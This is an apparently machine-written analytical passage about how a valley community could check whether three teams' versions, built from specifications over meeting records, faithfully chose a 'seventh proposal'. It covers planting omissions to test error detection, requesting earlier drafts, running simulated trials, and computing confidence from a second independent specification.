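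The estimate assumes that the real flaws are as easy to catch as the planted ones. A false promise is a single entry that somebody may remember and contradict. But if tenants kept quiet at meetings for decades, the records contain no false entry, and comparison will probably miss such flaws more often. The clerk should therefore plant omissions too, for instance by removing ten households from the membership list given to the people writing the specifications. The clerk must also record every change exactly and have the versions rerun on the true records before anyone acts on their answer.

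### What would help the three teams most

The teams have already returned the seventh proposal, so it is too late to seal their outputs. The community can still ask each team for its earlier drafts and their dates. If all three versions returned the seventh proposal the first time they ran, before any team had heard of another's result, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if two of them returned it only after a summer of repairs.

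A trial with simulated farmers could also change the members' confidence considerably. Earlier, they thought a shared error equally likely to affect 1% or 20% of questions, which made them 81% confident in a unanimous answer. That confidence would rise to 98% if the trial showed the rate was 1%, or fall to 67% if it was 20%. But these figures cover only whether the specification was executed faithfully, and the members are still only 70% confident in the specification itself.

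A second specification would therefore probably make the most difference. Suppose the tenants choose its author and the members are 70% confident in it too. If the two specifications have unrelated faults and a faithful version of the second also returns the seventh proposal, the members can be about 99% confident in that proposal. If it returns a different one, their confidence in the seventh should fall to about 43%. Agreement is weaker evidence if the specifications could share a fault. If half of the 30% chance of a bad specification comes from omissions that would lead both to the same wrong proposal, agreement raises the members' confidence only to about 80%.

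The new version should also use interviews, because the minutes contain so little from the tenants. Its builders should come from outside the valley and work with coded outputs, because everyone in the valley has now heard about the seventh proposal.
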